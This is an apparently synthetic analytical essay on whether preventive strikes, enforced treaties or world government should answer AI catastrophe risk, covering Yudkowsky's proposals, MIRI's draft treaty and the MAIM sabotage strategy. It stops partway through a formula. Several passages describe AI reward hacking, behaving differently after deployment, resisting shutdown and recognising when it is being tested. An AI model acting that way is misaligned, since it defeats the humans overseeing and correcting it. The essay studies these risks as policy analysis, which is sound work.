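# Preventive Military Force and World Government as Answers to AI Catastrophe, and Why Most Analysts Reject Them

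## What preventive war, pre-emptive strikes and world government mean

Several companies are openly trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape its makers' control and kill everyone, including people in countries that had banned it. A few writers argue either that states may bomb any foreign AI project that could do this, or that one authority must govern AI work in every country. Most security analysts who have examined these proposals reject both, and look for measures that keep the peace and leave states independent.

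The debate concerns two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence (ASI) is far better than people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the gap between ASI and people could be as wide as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to ASI might be short, because AI that can do AI research would help build better AI, which would do the research faster still. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would at least delay the economic effects.

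As of late 2026, AI coding agents do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI models, and the most advanced models can often tell when their developers are testing them. A few scholars argue that AGI has already arrived, but nobody has built a superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Later forecasts put the date considerably earlier.

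### Prevention and pre-emption

A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. The standard example is the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops massed in Sinai. A preventive war begins earlier, when no attack is imminent but the attacker wants to stop a rival from becoming a threat later. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was preventive. Patrick Sullivan recounts in the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* that Israel struck before the reactor had started up. Iraq maintained that the reactor was only for scientific research, and Israel called the raid self-defence.

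In the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute complained that officials and many analysts confuse pre-emption, which is not controversial, with prevention, which is. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, argues that the two differ in evidence rather than moral principle. Troops massing on a border are better grounds for expecting an attack than a guess about the distant future. But such good grounds are rare, and the essay cites a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three pre-emptive wars in a century.

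Nearly every proposal to use force against AI is preventive. The target would be a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, or the building where the run takes place. Nobody at the site is preparing an attack. Harm would follow only if the run succeeded, the model was as capable as outsiders fear, and it then either escaped control or its owners turned it on someone. A strike before then would rest on a forecast. People still often use "preemption" loosely to cover such strikes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, described one end of the American debate as a policy of "military preemption" to keep anyone from building AGI.

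Supporters of a strike fairly reply that the last safe moment to act may come long before any attack. Sullivan concedes this about nuclear programmes. A state cannot wait for its rival's first successful test, because a failed strike could then bring nuclear retaliation, but a peaceful programme might cross every earlier threshold too. He concludes that there is probably no real tipping point and that a government has to pick one. The line is even harder to draw with AI. A training run that might produce a superintelligence might instead produce only a better office assistant, and its developers may not know which until they test the result. The terms "preventive" and "pre-emptive" hardly fit when the fear is of an accident, because the project's owners intend no attack, now or later.

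### Why AI development has physical targets

Force is a conceivable answer only because the most advanced AI needs heavy industry. For at least a decade, progress has come from putting ever more data and computing power into deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. During a training run, specialised chips pass data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The chips are mostly graphics processors from the American company Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's, and a large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange results during a run, so companies place them close together in data centers.

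The largest AI data center listed by the research group Epoch AI is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its chips draw 1,246 megawatts, more than enough to power a city the size of San Diego. The 99 AI data centers on the list have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026.

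AI data centers are also concentrated in a few countries. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the capacity of identifiable AI-oriented data centers at 13.8 GW in 2024, with 67% of it in the United States. Under the plans companies have disclosed, the total would reach 48.5 GW by 2030 across just 391 facilities, with 93% of it in ten countries. China trails the United States by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

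Outsiders can study AI data centers through satellite images and building permits, as Epoch AI does. Its estimate in *Huawei Horinger* rests partly on images of the site and a model of the site's cooling equipment. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes using such imagery as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements.

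Armed forces can also strike data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware, in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, reported that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's regional cloud, and that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considered it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The British defence institute RUSI, in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, judged it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately. The attack showed that cheap drones can disable a data center, but it isn't a precedent for preventive force against AI, because Iran was already at war and was striking cloud services.

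The largest data centers are easy to find because of their size, but detection quickly gets harder as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Power use doesn't distinguish the smallest sites from other buildings, since a hospital, hotel or supermarket can draw as much. An attacker or inspector can therefore count on finding the giant campuses but few others.

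### Two dangers with different remedies

One danger is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and notes that cases where regaining control is impossible need not end in extinction; some would leave humanity permanently marginalized.

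AI could cause a catastrophe without malice. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A system can also behave well in training for reasons its developers never see, then act differently once deployed. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. People would suffer as a side effect. Stephen Hawking compared them to ants whose hill is in the way of a hydroelectric scheme.

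Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios and recommends continued monitoring. Weak plausibility is a reason to fund research but a poor basis for an airstrike. Still, the review will not reassure someone who expects the first clear evidence to arrive too late.

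The other danger is that an AI that does exactly what its owners want could give them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could impose their will on every rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations as possible routes to it. Some analysts worry that AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence that lets nothing through.

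Patell and Guest are far from sure that such an advantage is possible. Its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. But a government may act on its fear before anyone knows who is right. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described this as a plan to destroy Chinese data centers, which goes well beyond an exercise.

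Much confusion comes from treating two dangers as one, losing control of AI and a rival gaining an advantage from it. If the fear is loss of control, a laboratory in California is as much of a threat as an equally advanced one in Hangzhou, and a state that bombs its rival's data centers while running its own removes only one source of catastrophe. Only a limit that binds everyone, including the enforcer, addresses that fear. If the fear is a rival's advantage, a state's own project looks like protection. The state can then try to sabotage the rival, outrun it, steal its technology, or obtain the rival's promise not to abuse its lead. None of this makes AI easier to control, and outrunning the rival probably makes matters worse because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, a race tempts everyone to skimp on safety. A halt that all sides could verify would address both dangers, but it would require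 agreement between the governments that trust each other least.

### From treaty to world government

Plans to bind everybody differ in how much coercion they involve. The history of nuclear weapons supplies a parallel for most of the steps.

| Step | What states accept | What happens to a state that refuses | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Limits on their own AI work, perhaps with inspections | Other states may protest or retaliate as they see fit | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
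| Treaty with enforcement | The same limits, plus agreed penalties | Members impose sanctions or, in the strictest versions, use force | Non-Proliferation Treaty, backed by inspections and Security Council sanctions |
| World authority | Binding rules from a body above them, perhaps in one field only | The authority itself acts, and no state has a veto | Baruch Plan of 1946, which never took effect |
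| World government | General rule by one government with a monopoly of force | It has no independence left with which to refuse | None |

Even a treaty, the mildest step, depends on verification. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be similarly tempted to cover the giant data center campuses and leave out whatever inspectors cannot see.

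The largest jump in the table is from arrangements that bind only their members to those that claim authority over every state. A treaty, even one with penalties, draws its authority from the states that signed it. If its members bomb a data center in a country that never signed, they are waging preventive war, and every objection to preventive war applies despite the treaty. A world authority would claim the right to act against any state, even without that state's consent. It could still limit itself to AI, whereas a world government would also take over taxes, schools and borders from national governments.

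The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, singleton, for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would be a singleton, and so would a country that had used a decisive strategic advantage to subdue the rest. A singleton could therefore arise without any agreement among states.

### The four positions

Writers who mainly fear losing control of AI tend to favour a worldwide ban on superintelligence, backed by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Others worry more that a rival will become dominant, and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. The case for a world authority with global surveillance draws most on Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis,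 which says that some future invention could make the destruction of civilization almost certain unless governments become far better at preventing it.

Most security analysts prefer restraint, which involves neither strikes nor world government. Patell and Guest want the United States to consider ways to commit credibly to never using powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. They argue that this option deserves consideration alongside the others, not that it is the best. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, to discourage anyone from launching one.

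## The case for a worldwide ban enforced by force

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), respected those who signed but did not sign himself, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He published his own proposal in TIME on March 29.

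### Yudkowsky's 2023 article

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the prediction that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI much smarter than people, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argues that nobody knows how to make such an AI care about human beings, because nobody can read the enormous arrays of numbers that training produces. An AI that didn't care could kill us without hating us, just to use our atoms for something else.

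He added that engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive this one to try again. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach GPT-4. Yudkowsky guessed that making superintelligence safe could easily take half that long, about 30 years, so a six-month pause looked pointless.

Because of this prediction, he calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He would like to exempt AI trained only on biology problems, but says he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. He wants governments to shut down every large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) and track every GPU sold. He also wants them to cap the computing power allowed for any training run, and to lower the cap as algorithms become more efficient.

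Yudkowsky then wrote that if a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This sentence made the article famous. "Rogue" here includes a data center in a country that never joined the agreement and so has not broken it.

He also argued that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. This ranking makes sense given his prediction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and a hostile superintelligence would not. But a reader who thinks AI catastrophe is a real possibility, not a certainty, cannot rank the two so easily. Most of the dispute about his proposal stems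 from this disagreement over how likely the catastrophe is.

### State force and private violence

Critics soon accused Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes. Two days after the article appeared, he denied this and said he wanted to keep the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the alliance should carry out a conventional strike even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He also conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance openly prepared to strike a non-member would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which is a poor precedent for striking a nuclear-armed country because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

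Others accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence. His longest reply is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky accepts that all law ultimately rests on force. For example, someone who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses the fine, then tries to escape from jail may be shot. But in a well-run state, people can avoid the violence by learning the rules and following them, and that violence comes from a short list of known sources. Private attacks have neither feature, which is why most people fear them more than tax enforcement.

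His other reason is that a ban works only if it holds everywhere, and a lone attacker cannot bring that about. If an AI executive resigned or died, the company would appoint another. If a company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research, he argues, would only delay everyone's death a little rather than save 5% of humanity.

The practical reason is stronger because it should persuade even someone desperate enough to ignore morality. The moral distinction is harder to apply to a foreign government. A country that has been clearly warned can predict a strike and avoid it, so the strike passes Yudkowsky's test, but it would still enforce a rule that the country had no part in making. One reader also objected in a comment on the essay that states can be capricious too, so state force is not always predictable.

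### From a book to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the proposal more specific in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They propose moving all computing power that could train or run more powerful AI to places where observers from several treaty powers could monitor it. The book suggests making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 without monitoring.

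Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, quotes the book's wider programme, in which governments would criminalise AI research and a coalition would destroy rogue data centers by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. A footnote in the book warns desperate readers that private violence would be ineffective.

The review in Reason calls all this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It also objects that the book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes any intelligent system dangerous by definition, whereas a map application can predict traffic without being able to clear it. The distinction between predicting and steering is sound, but it is less reassuring now that companies deliberately build AI agents that plan and act. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that more mainstream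 AI safety organisations think such policies would be impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy if anyone did implement them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI tried to show what implementing the ban would involve by drafting an agreement of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They argue that the ban must be global because a partial one would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

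The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. Both must agree before the Council acts, and either can veto the technical body that runs the inspections. They can add members to the Council. Other countries may join the agreement and suggest amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI agreement can work without the two countries that lead the field, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

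The draft defines legal training by how much computation it uses, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
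| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Legal only in a declared, monitored facility |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using the old models but could not substantially retrain them. The drafters call their numbers best guesses.

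Members would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from the training rules. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could reach the lower training threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one.

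Finding the smaller clusters would be the difficult part. The drafters think a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Enforcing a limit of 16 chips would therefore depend more on sales records, police work and informers than on satellites. Members would have to offer informers asylum to encourage them to come forward.

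The register has another use because, as the commentary notes, chips in known places are easier to disable if a member breaks the agreement. A state that signs would therefore be giving its rivals a list of sites they might attack. That might strengthen the ban, since no member could expect to get far before the others stopped it. It would also make joining frightening for any government that doubts the others' good faith.

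Limits on chips would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Members could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach research that the technical body classes as prohibited. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the technical body could track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Narrow research, such as work on drug discovery, would remain legal.

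### When members may use force

Article XII of the agreement gives members the right to take Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. They may target anyone, including other members.

Any member can decide for itself whether to take a Protective Action. The Executive Council may recommend one after finding a violation, but Article XII does not require a member to wait for a recommendation. The Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions on the attacker, or even recommend Protective Actions. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, which a smaller member could not do.

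The acting state needs "credible evidence" that someone is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. An attacker would therefore have to show only that an illegal run was under way or imminent, not that it could produce anything dangerous. A country that repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can already download, would count as trying to create superintelligence.

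The presumption exists because a rule that required proof of danger would never permit action in time. But it lets states use force in response to a broken limit that is deliberately set far below the point of danger. An attack must still be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing a modest training run that diplomacy could end. How much protection these requirements give depends on how a state interprets them.

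The article cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and calls such action "pre-emptive". The action is preventive, since only the AI work has to be imminent, not the harm it might cause.

Protective Actions are a last resort. Members should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In a dispute between members, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can also order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, but again only by consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of itself.

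The rule has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could easily cover most cases, since Article XII is justified entirely by how fast AI threats develop. Sanctions take months to work, and a large training run may finish sooner. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

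As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacker concludes that the threat is over. It may not use the attack to change a regime, seize resources or annex territory. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, but this duty is "subject to mission requirements".

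These are real restraints, and stating them in advance would make a pretext easier to recognise. In the most ambitious clause, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action against them as a provocation and not to retaliate. If either founder cheated, the other could bomb its data centers and expect no reprisal. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing keeping that promise, and a country that never signed would not be bound by it.

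A state may withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It remains a legitimate target after it leaves. The draft is an enforced treaty among its members that also comes close to being a world authority over AI for all other states.

### Why supporters want an open threat

Treaties of this kind often don't mention the use of force. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think the ban depends on deterrence, and a threat deters only if people know about it. Yudkowsky gives the same reason to those who wish he had been more tactful. He argues that wars often begin because one side fails to see what the other will fight for. On one view, Hitler took Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 for weakness. Saddam Hussein may have misread American diplomats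 in a similar way before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky applies this to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole enough chips to build an unmonitored data center, he would have the United States and China say plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He expects that North Korea would comply, or at least would not answer a strike with nuclear weapons, because doing so would be suicidal. If he is right that it would comply, the threat would do almost no harm, because nobody would have to carry it out.

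This is a good argument for clarity once the great powers have agreed, but it is much less useful for working out how they would reach agreement. It depends on Washington and Beijing fearing superintelligence more than war and convincing everyone else that they do. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. If one power made the threat alone while its own laboratories kept working, the threat would look like an attempt to win the race to superintelligence.

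An open threat also addresses the difficulty of justifying individual strikes. Any one illegal run, even a large one, would most likely produce nothing dangerous, so a government weighing that run alone could rarely justify attacking a nuclear-armed state. Supporters reply that a strike protects the whole ban, because if one country gets away with a breach, others have less reason to hold back and the race starts again.

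That reply depends on the strength of the case for the ban, which the MIRI draft rests on a more modest premise than Yudkowsky's. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable, because societies already spend heavily on preventing accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The 10% figure has some support among researchers. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, though most put the chance lower.

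Even if the figure is right, the value of a ban also depends on how much of the danger it removes and how much danger its enforcement adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would halve a 10% risk of extinction, and that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. Counting only people now alive and ignoring every other consequence, the ban would be expected to save more lives than it took if enforcing it carried less than a 10% chance of such a war. If the ban removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even point would fall to 1%. If extinction were nearly certain without a ban, as Yudkowsky believes, a ban that halved the risk would, by the same measure, be worth almost any chance of such a war.

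The 10% argument strongly supports an expensive treaty. Whether it also justifies strikes on nuclear powers depends on how well the ban would work and how likely a strike would be to escalate. Anyone who gives weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept more risk of war, provided that humanity could recover from the war.

### The costs supporters accept

The day after his article, Yudkowsky wrote that an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright, and that critics are entitled to argue that such a treaty isn't worth it.

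Scher and colleagues also list less dramatic drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement would also create opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they believe fewer than the present race does. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and regret having to propose them.

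They also acknowledge that the agreement might fail. Leaders could suspect that someone was secretly building superintelligence, and would then have to choose between living with that suspicion and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. They do not list war among the costs, although Article XII describes Protective Actions as escalatory.

Many people want a ban on superintelligence without calling for force to uphold it. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement in favour of a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely. The statement does not mention the use of force.

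The campaign group ControlAI has a more detailed plan. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for a global prohibition on superintelligence with mutual inspections. Its terms would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so that no government had to go first. They oppose a ban on new data centers in the United States alone, which they call unilateral disarmament. They name export controls, sanctions, tariffs and trade embargoes as penalties. They do not ask for airstrikes, but they say countries have a legitimate right to self-defence against any state that pursues superintelligence, and they set no limit on what that right would allow.

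## The case for threatening a rival's AI projects

Without waiting for a treaty, a state that fears a rival's superintelligence could spy on the rival's project, covertly sabotage it, or threaten to destroy the data centers where it runs. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy based on this possibility with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that the great powers will hold one another back by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and recommends ways to make this less likely to end in war. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics and clarified several parts of the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

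### Two reasons to fear the same project

A rival that is close to building superintelligence might lose control of the system, which would endanger people everywhere, or keep control and possibly gain a decisive strategic advantage over other governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a government that learns of such a project has a reason to interfere in both cases. It doesn't have to guess whether the rival's engineers are competent, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

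Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be right to worry that it could lose control of them.

The fear of domination needs more assumptions. Superintelligence would have to give its owner an advantage that nobody else could match, and other states would have to doubt the owner's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about the speed of invention than about any single weapon. A state with superhuman scientists could keep fielding inventions faster than others could respond, and might eventually find a way around its enemies' nuclear deterrents. They also remark that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

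The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether anyone could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could be enough once AI does AI research entirely on its own, a stage they call intelligence recursion. Today's research, in which AI assists but people remain in charge, does not count. The first state to reach that stage might pull away before anyone caught up. They note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both written about gains of this kind. AI executives have a commercial interest in such forecasts, but a defence ministry cannot safely assume they are wrong.

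A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into power. In his report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes argues that a state with AGI would need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. Stokes is writing about AGI rather than superintelligence, so he does not refute Hendrycks and Khoja. But his caution matters for deciding when to attack, because a government that treats AGI as the point of no return might attack a project that would never have given anyone dominance.

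Each great power has the same two reasons to fear the others, and under MAIM each can attack the others' data centers. Governments therefore restrain one another even if none restrains itself. This partly answers the objection that a state that destroys foreign data centers while running its own removes only one source of catastrophe, but the answer fails if only one side is able to attack.

### Why sabotage looks easier than defence

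The strategy depends on AI projects being hard to protect, and Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons why they are. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to move underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to steal what it wants. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

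An attacker needs only one of these weaknesses, so a defender would have to fix them all. That would take time and money the defender could otherwise spend on AI. A state in a close race can therefore either protect its project and risk falling behind, or keep up its pace and stay exposed.

Data centers have protection against intruders but not against drones and missiles, as Axios observed in *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) after the Iranian strikes in the Gulf. But the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centers will be inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Striking one would be very dangerous, because a missile landing in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

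The claim that sabotage is easier than defence is strongest for spying and cyberattacks, which borders do little to stop, and weakest for bombing, where the difficulty is political. Some worried states also lack good options for spying and cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

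### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore arrange the possible attacks in order of severity. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got. It would then turn to covert sabotage, making a training run fail or produce a disappointing model without a public confrontation. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is the precedent. If covert methods were not enough, the state could launch open cyberattacks and then physically attack data centers, though the three think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. After that, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

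The order gives both sides chances to stop. A government that answers the first signs of danger with a minor disruption can show it is serious, then wait for the rival's response. Hendrycks and Khoja would save the harshest threats for especially risky work, above all intelligence recursion. They hope a rival would then choose safer methods even if it kept building better AI.

They expect the ladder to be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it also rejected talks and inspections, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps", a phrase that could cover an airstrike. The inference about intentions is questionable, because a state that fortifies its data centers and turns inspectors away may simply be afraid of sabotage.

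Hendrycks and Khoja make two claims about covert attacks that are hard to reconcile. They argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters rivals whatever its source. They also argue that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival learns very little from a training run that fails for no visible reason. Its engineers may blame a software fault or suspect the wrong country. For an attack to work as a warning, the rival has to be able to identify the attacker, who then loses the secrecy that made the attack relatively safe.

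### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison a teaching aid and base their argument on the particular features of AI. The two arrangements differ in most of what makes deterrence work.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI sabotage (MAIM) |
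|---|---|---|
| What is threatened | The rival's cities and people | The rival's most dangerous AI projects |
| When the threat is carried out | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds, once a rival sees it as an imminent threat |
| What the threat depends on | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay visible and vulnerable |
| What the target keeps afterwards | Very little | Its population, its armed forces and a chance to rebuild |
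| How long it should last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can move to something easier to verify |

MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption (strictly, it is prevention) and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Critics have complained that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja fairly answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because the sabotage itself removes the danger.

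The difference in timing also makes it harder for leaders to know when to act. Under MAD, a government can normally do nothing safely until a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake once it has happened. Under MAIM, waiting may be fatal, yet no single event shows when to act, so leaders have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a project has become too dangerous. If MAIM works badly, they may repeatedly decide that one has, and order some sabotage each time.

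What the target keeps also affects whether the threat deters anyone. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that giving up a project costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged. A simple model shows when this matters. Let *V* be the value to a state of reaching superintelligence first, and *A* the smaller value of the ordinary AI work that its rivals tolerate. If the state races, an attack stops it with probability *p* and leaves it with *L*. Racing then pays on average whenever

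(1 − *p*)*V* + *pL* > *A*.

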